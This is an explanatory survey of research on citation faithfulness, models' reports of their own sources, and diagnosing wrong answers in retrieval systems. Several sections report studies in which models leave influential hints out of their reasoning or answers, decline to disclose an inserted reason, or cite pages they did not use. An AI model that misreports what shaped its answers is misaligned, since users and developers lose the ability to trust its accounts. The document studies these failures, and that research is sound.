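Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built a reward from the removal tests used for context attribution. For a statement *r*, cited sentences *E* and full context *C*, the reward is:

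reward = log *p*(*r* | *E* alone) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The reward is high when the model can produce the statement from the cited sentences alone but not from the rest of the context. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model write up to ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer those citations to its original ones.

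The preferred citations in the training data were slightly longer on average, so a model trained on them directly learned to cite more text. On one dataset, only 63 percent of its citations were relevant. The researchers then padded the shorter, rejected citations with random nearby sentences to remove the difference in length, and the figure rose to 82 percent.

The combined method raised the citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 on a benchmark of long documents. Chuang and colleagues trained the model with a causal reward, but the benchmark uses GPT-4o to judge whether the cited sentences support each statement. The higher score therefore shows that the model's citations became more correct, but not whether they more faithfully reflect what the model used.

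The reward is also weakest where post-rationalization is most likely, on facts the model has memorized. If each page alone gives the same probability as the full context, the reward equals the leave-one-out score. In the earlier invented example, citing the right page would then earn about 3.5 for "Leipzig" but only 0.02 for "Berlin", which the model has memorized. Omitting the citation for "Berlin" would score almost as well, so the reward does little to train the model to cite the right page for such facts.

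Some training methods use a different stand-in for faithfulness. *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a 4-billion-parameter model for finding the paper that an author cited in a given passage. The system hides the paper the passage came from, so the model can't look up the answer in that paper's bibliography. This trains a useful research skill, but an author's citation shows at best what the author used, not what the model used.

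Khan and Bhuyan propose using their experiment in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words, but they haven't tried it. The model might learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage and still cite pages it hadn't used, so a fair test would need a method other than planting words. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is right, whether the citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. Replacing facts in the documents, as Abbas and colleagues did, would be a better check when the model already knows the answer.

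Rewarding a model only for citing sources that support its claims could make its citations a less reliable guide to what it used. Wallat and colleagues think that a model answering from memory should cite its own memory or leave the citation out. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, has another language model judge whether the cited text supports each claim. One part of the reward gives 1 to a fully supported claim and 0 to a claim that needs a citation but has none. A model that answers from memory would therefore score higher on this part by finding and citing a page that supports its answer than by leaving the citation out.

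## Can a model report its own source when asked?

We could have the model state the source of its answer, rather than infer it ourselves from a citation. Developers can train a model to separate information from memory and information from documents in its output, or a user can ask an ordinary model where its answer came from. The reply is a *source report*.

### Training a model to give two answers

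DisentQA, the model that Ella Neeman, Roee Aharoni and colleagues built in 2022, gives two answers to every question, one labelled contextual and the other parametric. They fine-tuned T5, an open model with up to 11 billion parameters, on questions that people had typed into Google. In every training example the parametric answer was the original, true one, and only the passage and the contextual answer varied. One of their questions asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania:

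| Passage | Contextual answer | Parametric answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original, about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The original with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None, or one on an unrelated subject | "Unanswerable" | Ukraine |

The model learns from the altered passages that its two answers can differ. It learns from the examples with missing or unrelated passages not to present a remembered answer as if it came from the passage.

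The researchers tested the model on 1,365 questions. When a passage contained a false answer, the model gave it as the contextual answer 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for a model trained only on original passages. When the passage was unrelated, it answered "unanswerable" 99.5 percent of the time. Both kinds of extra training were necessary to keep the model's two answers distinct. With false passages, the two answers were identical in 18.5 percent of cases for the full model and in more than 92 percent for versions that lacked either kind of training.

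When a model gives separate answers from a document and from memory, the user can see whether they disagree. If it gives "Bonn" from an old handbook and "Berlin" from memory, the user knows to check the handbook's date.

Agreement between the two answers is much less informative to the user, because both often come from the passage rather than from two independent sources. A real parametric answer shouldn't depend on the passage, because the weights are the same whatever the passage contains. But DisentQA's parametric answers were right 31.1 percent of the time with no passage and 74.9 percent with the original one. Many of them evidently came from the passage, which isn't surprising, since the training examples with original passages rewarded giving the same answer twice. Information from some false passages also leaked into the parametric answers. When the researchers replaced Sigmund Freud's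 name with Robert Remak's, both answers named Remak as the founder of psychoanalysis.

With current models, it is safer to ask the question in two separate runs, one with the documents and one without. In the closed-book run, the model can't copy from the documents because it doesn't have them. This method requires a second query and, like any closed-book test, doesn't show which source produced the original answer.

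Later work has developed parts of the idea. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains a model to keep a correct remembered answer when the retrieved text is wrong. This improves the model's choice of source but doesn't teach it to report that choice. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) trains a model on documents paired with their titles, then teaches it to name the relevant title when it answers from memory.

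### Asking an ordinary model

Models without any such training will still reply if someone asks whether an answer came from the document or from memory. Kirill Afendulev and colleagues investigated what determines the reply in *Context or Knowledge*. They considered three explanations:

- The model rereads the document and checks whether it contains the answer.
- The model compares the answer with its memory. If "Tokyo" doesn't fit what it has stored about France, the answer must have come from the document.
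- The model reads a trace that its own processing left behind while it was answering.

Only a trace could make the report a record of how the model reached its answer.

To tell these apart, the researchers edited the model's *key-value cache*. For each token it reads or writes, a model stores two lists of numbers at every layer, a key and a value. The key determines which later tokens will draw on this one, and the value holds the information they take from it. Both are stored so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

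A token's cached numbers also depend on the text before it. For example, the numbers cached for the question "What is the capital of France?" are different after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow. Researchers can therefore change what the model has stored about a question without changing its wording.

The experiment began with 155 candidate facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books. The four open models, two from the OLMo family and two from Qwen, had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt told them to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted their memory, and otherwise to answer from memory. After the answer, the researchers asked for its source, and the model had to choose between "context" and "knowledge":

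| Document | Answer | Expected report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Knowledge |

The researchers kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, so they could attribute any later change to their edits.

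They first changed the document after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. No report changed in any of the four models. When they replaced the Tokyo sentence with the one about Canada, the model could quote the new sentence but still reported "context". When the model had answered "Paris" from memory and they then inserted the sentence about Paris, it still reported "knowledge". So rereading the document can't explain the reports.

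Next, the researchers took two runs that both answered "Paris", one with the Paris sentence and one with the snow sentence. They copied the cached question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. Every eligible report switched to match the run the cache came from, in both directions and in all four models. Copying the cache from a run of the same kind changed nothing. Because both answers were "Paris", comparing the answer with memory can't explain the switch. With Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2 to 100 percent of reports matched the copied cache.

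On the two smaller models, the researchers also looked for the part of the cache that affected the reports. They computed a direction by averaging the difference between the values stored after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one, then tested it on other types of fact. Adding or subtracting three times this difference reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of reports, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent. After such an edit, a model that had taken "Tokyo" from the document would report that it had used its own knowledge.

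### What the trace might record

These results are strong evidence about what a source report depends on. They don't show how often reports are right, because the researchers had already removed runs with unexpected reports. They removed at most 8 percent of runs in most conditions, but the task was very easy because every document was a single sentence that was clearly relevant or irrelevant.

It is also unclear what the trace records. In all four rows of the table, the expected report is "context" if the document is relevant and "knowledge" if it isn't. A trace that recorded only whether relevant evidence was available would produce the same reports as one that recorded which source the model used. The Paris sentence is the clearest example because either source could have produced the answer. Nobody knows which one the model used, yet "context" counted as the expected report.

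In three of the four models, copying only the cached question switched 75 to 100 percent of reports, while copying only the cached answer switched at most 3 percent. So most of what the report depends on was in place before the model wrote its answer. This is consistent with the trace being a record of the available evidence, but the model may also have chosen a source by then.

The researchers also applied their direction while the model was answering, and this changed which source it used. When the prompt told the two smaller models to follow the document, steering towards memory switched 71 percent of answers in one and 51 percent in the other. The signal is therefore connected to choosing a source as well as reporting one. But this doesn't settle the question either, because a model that no longer registered a relevant document would also fall back on memory.

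Another limitation is that the model had to choose between two labels. If the document and its memory both pushed the model towards "Paris", the best report would be "both", which wasn't an option.

### Would the model have given the same answer anyway?

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether a model could report an influence on its answer that they could check from outside. They gave the model a question along with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. The model had to end its reply with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". If the model gave the answer the information pointed to, they removed the information and asked the question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the same answer came back at most once, and as not influential if it came back three or four times.

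By this standard, the right report for "Berlin" is "none", because the model would have answered "Berlin" without the page. In *Context or Knowledge*, the expected report for the same kind of answer is "context". The first standard is whether the document changed the answer, and the second is whether the answer came from the document. A user who asks "Where did that come from?" could mean either, so neither reply is clearly wrong when the document and the model's own knowledge both support the answer.

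Zhou and colleagues tested whether eleven leading models would name a user's suggestion when it had influenced their answer. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of how often it named influential suggestions and how often it correctly left out the others. A model that always names the suggestion, never names it, or guesses would score 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine named only 1 to 31 percent of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 named 55 percent of the influential ones but also 23 percent of the others, and GPT-5 mini named 71 percent of the influential ones and 65 percent of the others. Models may handle user suggestions differently from retrieved pages, so these figures may not apply to assistants with search.

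The researchers then trained four open models to report their sources more accurately. They took each model's own replies, replaced the last line with the correct one according to the removal test, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and other AI systems' answers. Balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 across the models to 0.85–0.90. Training on shuffled labels left the reports at chance, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the improvement.

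These scores are less impressive when compared with a simple rule. Naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But when the answer agrees, the rule always names the suggestion, so it can't show whether the suggestion had any influence, and users can't see this either. The trained models did better than chance in these cases. But across several kinds of information, one trained model was wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases, mostly because it confused agreeing with a source and depending on it.

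### What models leave out of their explanations

Researchers studied whether models explain themselves truthfully before they studied source reports. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a hint in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

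Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. In a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of cases, but the final answer, which is what users read, mentioned it in only about 28.6 percent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks down 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of them and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. A model can mention a hint without admitting that it changed the answer, so the keyword counts probably overstate how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

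The gap between a model's reasoning and its final answers also persists after training. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answers. A developer who wants to know what influenced an answer can therefore learn more from the reasoning, if it is available, but users often see only the answer.

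Asking directly doesn't always help. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave out Einstein, then asked why Einstein was missing. The inserted sentence gave either a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, or an extreme one, hatred of humans:

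| Model | Disclosed a plausible reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Otherwise, the models usually gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The rates may be a little low because the researchers asked after every run, including runs where the model named Einstein anyway.

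The difference between the columns matters most for source reports. The model had the same access to the inserted sentence in both cases, so lack of access can't explain why it disclosed the extreme reason less often. Training that discourages hostile statements is a more likely cause. A question about documents is less sensitive, but a model might still omit a source it had been instructed to ignore.

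### Does a correct report require introspection?

A correct source report does not prove that a model can observe its own processing. Lindsey tested Claude models for this ability in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). In one experiment, Lindsey injected the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into the model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

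In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude came closer to reporting a source. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply. When asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, Claude said it had intended the word. As in the cache experiment, the report changed although the visible text stayed the same. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

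One reason for caution, given by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, is that a model can often work out the right report from the prompt. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, had found that two open models could predict, often well above chance, how strongly their activations represented a remembered answer and a conflicting one from the prompt. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers did at least as well with only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no access to the activations. This is probably because a name's familiarity helps predict whether a model will keep its remembered answer.

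This objection mostly doesn't apply to the cache experiment, because copying the cache changed the report while every visible word stayed the same. Their other objection is harder to answer. They tested whether open models could tell an injected concept from a prompt that pushed them towards the same concept, and the models often confused the two. The models may have been detecting only that something was unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that open models could notice an injection without reliably identifying the concept. A source report might similarly depend on a general signal that a relevant document is present.

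An accurate report can help a user whether or not it comes from introspection, but how the model produces the report affects when it will be wrong. If the model says it used a document whenever a relevant one is in its prompt, the report will be wrong when the model answered from memory, which is one of the cases where users most need an accurate report.

How accurately a model reports its source can also depend on when it is asked. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six open models complete pairs of words, with either the user or the model supplying the second word. When asked immediately who had supplied it, the models identified their own words every time. When asked after a list of pairs, without feedback, they identified only 38 percent of their own words, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and attributed the rest to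 the user. The experiment didn't involve facts or documents, but it suggests that models identify sources less reliably late in a long conversation than straight after an answer. An assistant that confuses its own words with a user's could also treat its earlier guess as something the user had told it.

### When is a source report evidence?

A report is evidence to the extent that a model gives it more often when it is true than when it is false. GPT-5.5 names 55 percent of the suggestions that influenced its answer and 23 percent of those that did not. If a suggestion has an even chance of having influenced the answer, a report naming it raises that chance from 50 percent to 0.55/(0.55 + 0.23), or about 70 percent. For GPT-5 mini the same calculation gives 52 percent, so its report is almost no evidence. Both figures are probably too high for answers that agree with the suggestion, because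 the rates for suggestions that had no influence (23 percent for GPT-5.5 and 65 percent for GPT-5 mini) also cover answers that rejected the suggestion.

No one has measured such rates for documents in most models. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical ratings of their own internal states, recommends against using a self-report as a measurement unless someone has shown that it tracks the state that existed before the question. For source reports, that means comparing a particular model's replies with the results of removal or replacement tests, using the same wording and similar documents. Without that check, the model could be naming a document because it plausibly fits the answer, as in a post-rationalized citation.

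Those checks work best when the document and the model's memory disagree, which is also when the user least needs the model's report. If a document says the capital of France is Tokyo and the model answers "Tokyo", a user who has read the document knows where the answer came from. When the document and the model's memory both give "Paris", the user can't tell the source from the text and, as with the probes, nobody has true labels to check the report against. A user who mainly wants to know whether the documents made a difference can instead run the closed-book test by turning off search and asking again in a new conversation.

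## How does knowing the source help a developer fix a wrong answer?

Developers who investigate a wrong answer from a retrieval system tend to look at the documents first. In *RAG Without the Lag* (2025), Romero Lauro, Shankar and colleagues watched 12 engineers experienced with such systems spend 45 minutes each improving one. The system answered questions from 220 documents on a hospital's website. The engineers used RAGGY, a tool that shows each step between question and answer and lets a developer change one step and rerun the rest. Eleven checked the retriever before anything else, even when the output suggested that the model had reasoned badly. One engineer refused to work on other parts until the retriever returned the right documents.

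A developer can sensibly start by checking whether the prompt contains the text needed to answer the question. If a hospital's award policy is missing, rewording the instructions won't supply it, and the model is unlikely to have learned such a local fact in training. But finding the right text in the prompt shows only that the model could have used it. The model may have answered from memory instead, in which case a better search won't help.

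Starting with retrieval can also leave a developer with the wrong explanation. Retrieval systems usually cut documents into short passages, called chunks, before indexing them. When the search returned the wrong chunks, one engineer blamed vague queries and added a step to rewrite them. That didn't work, and the engineer later made the chunks larger. Another engineer made them larger straight away. The two ended up with similar systems, and Romero Lauro and colleagues report that participants sometimes explained incorrectly why a change had helped. A developer with the wrong explanation may well apply the same fix to the next fault, where it doesn't help. The study had no comparison group, and its tool made retrieval unusually easy to adjust, which may have encouraged participants to start there.

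### Four checks, in order

Suppose the shop from the earlier example has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, and its support bot tells a customer "30 days". Four checks narrow down the fault:

1. Read the prompt the model received and look for the current refund policy.
2. If there is refund text in the prompt, decide whether it is enough to answer the question.
3. Compare the answer with that text.
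4. Ask the question closed-book, several times.

The order matters because a developer learns little from an answer's departure from the text if the text couldn't have answered the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the second check. A context is sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

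The definition doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer, so a developer can apply it to live questions whose answers nobody has checked. A language model can also apply it. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult examples. Searching the text for the correct answer agreed with the labels 81 percent of the time, and it requires knowing the answer in advance.

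For the refund bot, the old policy page is sufficient by this definition, because "30 days" is a plausible answer given that page. A developer therefore has to check separately whether the text is current. If the prompt contains both the old and the new policy and nothing shows which one applies, the text is contradictory and so is not sufficient.

Whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question is still a better way to sort errors than whether it is relevant. Each question in the MuSiQue dataset requires facts from several passages, which are supplied with it, yet the automatic check classified the text as insufficient for 55.4 percent of the questions. Joren and colleagues also found that models often gave wrong answers when the text was sufficient, so better retrieval alone can't remove all the errors. When the text was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 were still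 right 35 to 62 percent of the time. The researchers believe this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training.

The third and fourth checks are easier for a wrong answer than for a right one. It is hard to tell which source drove an answer when the page and the model's memory agree, and answers they agree on are usually correct. If the page gives 14 days and the bot answers 30, the answer didn't come from the page unless the model misread it. If the model also answers "30 days" without the page, memory is the most likely source.

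A shop's bot may answer "30 days" when that outdated figure is both on the shop's page and in the model's memory. Removing the page then leaves the answer unchanged, even though the page is wrong and the shop has to replace it. Replacing the page may not change the answer either, because the old figure is still in the model's memory. The developer has two faults to fix and may discover the second only after repairing the first. To find out sooner, the developer can put an unlikely number, such as 17 days, in a test copy of the page. If the bot still answers "30 days", correcting the page won't be enough.

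Each combination of results points to a different repair:

| What the developer finds | Probable fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| No refund policy in the prompt, and "30 days" closed-book | The search missed the page and the model used its memory | Improve the search, and tell the bot to admit when it has no policy page |
| Only the old policy in the prompt | The datastore is out of date | Delete the old page and index the new one |
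| Both policies, without dates | The text is contradictory | Filter out old versions, or add dates |
| The new policy, cut off before the number | The chunk is incomplete | Use larger or overlapping chunks |
| The complete new policy, no "30 days" anywhere in the prompt, and "30 days" closed-book | Memory overrode the page | Change the prompt, train the model, or damp the layers linked to memory |
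| The complete new policy, next to a 30-day exchange period | The model took the wrong number from the text | Remove the distracting text, or use a more capable model |
| Only a delivery page that mentions 30 days, and "14 days" closed-book | Irrelevant text displaced a correct memory | Filter out irrelevant pages |
| No documents connected to the bot, and "30 days" closed-book | The memory is wrong | Supply the policy page, or correct the weights |

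These are starting hypotheses, because replies vary and two faults can occur together. After making the repair, a developer should ask the question again several times, along with some questions the bot previously answered correctly.

### Missing, incomplete or outdated text

The most common fix among the engineers who used RAGGY was to make the chunks larger. A larger chunk is more likely to include both "14 days" and the heading that explains what the number means. It also includes more text unrelated to refunds, so several engineers then had to adjust the prompt to keep the model focused on the relevant part. Others added a step to rewrite queries, since people type things like "ovr awrd polcy", or a reranking step, which sorts the search results again by relevance.

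None of these changes helps if the datastore still holds the old policy. A better search might even find the outdated page more reliably. Someone has to delete the page or add a filter that excludes superseded versions, which is a reason to diagnose the problem before tuning the retriever.

Knowing the cause of a wrong answer matters more when repairs are slow to test. In most systems, changing the chunk size means indexing the whole collection again, which can take hours. RAGGY avoids this delay by preparing hundreds of indexes in advance, a one-time step that can take over an hour. On average, 71.3 percent of the retrieval changes each engineer made with it would normally have required reindexing. The cause still matters when trials are instant, because a repair that works for one question may fail on the next if the developer has misunderstood why it worked.

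When the right text doesn't exist, the best repair may be to have the bot decline. Retrieved text seems to make models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without retrieved text but only 52 percent with it. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence estimate to predict which answers would be wrong, and withheld the riskiest. Among the questions that the models still answered, the share of correct answers improved by 2 to 10 percent. A bot that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose the many correct answers that models give from memory. The old refund page passes the sufficiency check, so neither approach would reliably stop the bot from quoting it.

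### When memory overrides good text

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model to follow its documents, the obvious fix when it seems to ignore them, can replace one error with another. The paper distinguishes two errors that occur when the documents contradict what the model has learned. In an *over-confidence error*, the model keeps its remembered answer and ignores the text. In an *incorrect-match error*, it gives up the remembered answer but takes the wrong one from the text. A refund bot that wrongly answers "30 days" with the current policy in its prompt could be making either error, the second if the prompt also mentions a 30-day exchange period.

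The researchers measured both errors on versions of MuSiQue and SQuAD with altered facts. They compared a plain retrieval system with one whose prompt favoured the text and one that adjusted the model's word probabilities to favour the text:

| System | MuSiQue, kept memory | MuSiQue, wrong match | SQuAD, kept memory | SQuAD, wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
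| Adjusted prompt | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Adjusted probabilities | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Some of these repairs did little to reduce the two kinds of error combined. On SQuAD, the new prompt lowered the total from 23.5 to 23.1 percent, while adjusting the probabilities raised it to 25.4. A developer who tracked only the total would conclude that the prompt had done nothing, although it had nearly halved one error and doubled the other. On MuSiQue, the prompt lowered the total from 18.8 to 15.4 percent, while adjusting the probabilities raised it to 21.6. Every question in these tests involved a conflict, so ordinary users would encounter both errors less often.

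Zhang and colleagues propose a repair in which the model compares its memory with the text before answering. The model first writes down what it remembers about the question, the system finds the passages closest to those facts, and the model then reasons about any differences. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the altered questions rose from 67.8 to 79.9 percent on MuSiQue and from 69.5 to 86.3 percent on SQuAD. It rose by a little over one point on unaltered questions. The method adds several steps to every answer, and an answer to an altered question counts as accurate if it follows the altered text. A bot that compared "30 days" from memory with "14 days" on a page would still need evidence that the page was newer.

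Developers with access to a model's weights can intervene more directly. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which researchers think stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, measured what share of each network's neurons were active while Llama 3 8B wrote an answer. In a band of middle and later layers, the share was higher for answers that contradicted the supplied text. They chose the eight layers with the largest difference and scaled down their feed-forward networks:

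new output = *λ* × normal output

The model works normally when *λ* is 1, and the eight networks contribute nothing when *λ* is 0. The main version sets *λ* to 0 and then trains the model to rely more on its documents.

The researchers tested this on questions where the model's usual closed-book answer contradicted accurate text. Across six question sets, the share of answers that matched the text rose from 63.4 to 69.5 percent, and the share that matched the model's memory fell from 10.9 to 6.2 percent. Training without damping the layers also reached 69.5 percent, with 7.0 percent matching memory, so damping accounted for only 0.8 points of the drop in remembered answers.

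Switching off the eight networks has large side effects. It left closed-book accuracy on school mathematics problems at 10 percent, compared with 64 percent for a model with ordinary training. Setting *λ* back to 1 restored the accuracy. These layers do more than hold outdated facts, so a developer would want to damp them only for questions that come with a reliable document and need little else from the model, which requires diagnosing each question.

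Huang and colleagues also read 50 of the answers that the finished system still got wrong:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| The answer partly matched the expected one | 24 |
| The memory error persisted | 11 |
| The test data was wrong | 10 |
| The text was ambiguous | 3 |
| The model invented something | 2 |

In 10 of these cases there may have been no fault to fix, and in 24 more the answer was at least partly right, so it is worth confirming that an answer is wrong before looking for its cause. The 11 memory errors typically involved dates, counts and names, and a refund period is the same kind of fact. When the researchers ran each of those questions five times, the model gave the same wrong answer every time in 8 of the 11 cases. Asking again won't fix such an error, and damping eight layers evidently doesn't remove everything the model has stored.

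### When text displaces a correct memory

Retrieved text can also spoil an answer the model would have got right by itself. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, first asked small models 1,000 questions without retrieved text to find which answers each model knew. On the known questions, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters lost 51 to 64 percent of their correct answers when they received ordinary search results. They still lost 42 to 57 percent when the retrieved text included a passage containing the correct answer.

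Whether retrieval is worth having then depends on how much the model already knows. Let *p* be the share of questions that it can answer alone, *L* the share of those that it loses when text is added, and *G* the share of the other questions that it gains:

net change = (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

The 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5% of questions correctly without retrieved text. When given ordinary search results, it correctly answered 8.0% of the questions it had missed but got 51.2% of the questions it had known wrong, so overall accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. With passages that contained the answer, those figures were 14.6% and 41.6%, and accuracy rose by about 4 points. Overall accuracy combines these gains and losses, but a developer who measures known and unknown questions separately can see whether to work on finding better text or on protecting what the model already knows.

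The losses are probably exaggerated. Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording almost exactly, so a model that answered in a longer sentence after reading a passage would be marked wrong. The known questions were those where the closed-book answer had matched, so the score on them could only fall. A passage counted as containing the answer if the right words appeared anywhere in it, so when the answer was "Berlin", the night-life page could count even though it isn't sufficient context. The search also covered only about 2 percent of English Wikipedia, and its top five passages contained the answer for only about one question in six. But the effect isn't confined to one family of models. Llama 3.1 8B, which ran at a higher numerical precision than the others, also did worse with search results than without (17.5 against 24 percent at best). Today's leading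 models are far more capable and may resist distraction better.

In Pandey's test, allowing a 3-billion-parameter model to ignore unhelpful context did little to improve its answers. The model scored 12.5 percent when told to use the context only if it helped and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge, compared with 12.0 percent when told to answer from the context and 19.5 percent with no context.

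Sometimes the instruction causes the wrong answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that was told to answer only from the supplied context and to reply "Not enough information" if the context fell short. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. It was right 77.6 percent of the time with passages retrieved for the question, compared with 83.7 percent when it had no documents and was told to use its own knowledge. For example, it could name the American football team that Colin Kaepernick played for when it had no documents, but not when the search had returned the wrong ones.

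The model refused every question when given off-topic text, which is clear evidence that it followed its instruction. The six-point difference between the other two conditions is much weaker evidence, because Fasolino used only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous subjects, and the instructions differed between conditions.

A refusal like this may not need fixing. A shop would probably rather have its bot say it can't find the refund policy than give a number from memory, even if the number were right. But the same refusal would be useless for a question about a stable fact, such as the boiling point of water. The developer can tell the bot to use only the documents for subjects that change and let it use its memory for others. If the search keeps returning irrelevant pages, filtering them out before the model reads them addresses the cause more directly than either instruction.

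### When the memory itself is wrong

If a bot has no documents and answers "30 days", the easiest fix is usually to give it the policy page. The shop can update the page whenever the policy changes, and it doesn't need access to the model's weights. Correcting the model's memory makes more sense for companies that train models, because one error there can affect many products and questions for which nobody has supplied a document.

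A developer may want to know which training texts a model learned a false claim from. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a reply from one of the institute's OLMo models and, within seconds, finds training documents that contain long stretches of it word for word. The institute can show these documents because it publishes its training data, unlike the companies behind the leading closed models.

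OLMoTrace finds documents that share exact wording with a reply, which gives a developer a place to start looking. A match doesn't show that the document caused the reply, and the tool's makers warn against reading it that way. "You may return items within 30 days" probably appears on thousands of shops' pages. The model might equally have learned the 30-day period from a page that worded it differently, which a search for exact words would miss.

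Influence methods try to estimate the cause of a reply by calculating how its probability would change if a training document had counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model. Roughly, they compare how training on the document would change the model's weights with the change that would make the reply more likely. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. The method takes a lot of computation, and it describes small changes better than the complete removal of a document. Overdetermination is again a problem, because if the model learned "30 days" from thousands of pages, removing any one of them would change very little.

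After finding the training texts behind a wrong answer, a developer still has to correct the model. The developer could remove the texts and train again, which is rarely practical for one fact, or edit the weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues showed how to change a single fact by altering the weights of one feed-forward network in the model. But Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models often failed to update facts that followed from the edited one. For example, a bot edited to give a refund period of 14 days might still tell a customer that a return after three weeks is allowed. Large numbers of edits can also damage a model's other abilities, as Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024.

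An accurate explanation of where in the model an answer came from may be of little use to a developer choosing how to fix it. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues used a form of activation patching to identify the layers that seemed to store a fact, and found that these were not a reliable guide to which layers would be best to edit.

### Do diagnostic tools lead to better repairs?

The best evidence that diagnosis improves repair comes from automatic systems. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, built one for agents that alternate between searching and reasoning. When an agent gives a wrong answer, a small model reads the full record of what it did, judges whether the evidence was sufficient, chooses one of four error types and finds the earliest faulty step. The system keeps the work before that step and repairs the rest:

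| Error type | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The answer was right but in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer |
| Reasoning | The evidence was sufficient but the conclusion was wrong | Reason again from the same evidence |
| Retriever | A good query failed to find the evidence | Reword the query and fetch more documents |
| Search | The agent searched for the wrong thing | Plan the remaining steps again |

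A fair test of Doctor-RAG has to compare it with starting over, because a second attempt will correct some errors by luck. With one common type of agent running on the open model Qwen3-8B, starting over corrected 12.2 percent of failures, and Doctor-RAG corrected 21.8 percent. Doctor-RAG was also faster, taking 308 seconds on one set of questions, including the diagnosis, compared with 713 for starting over.

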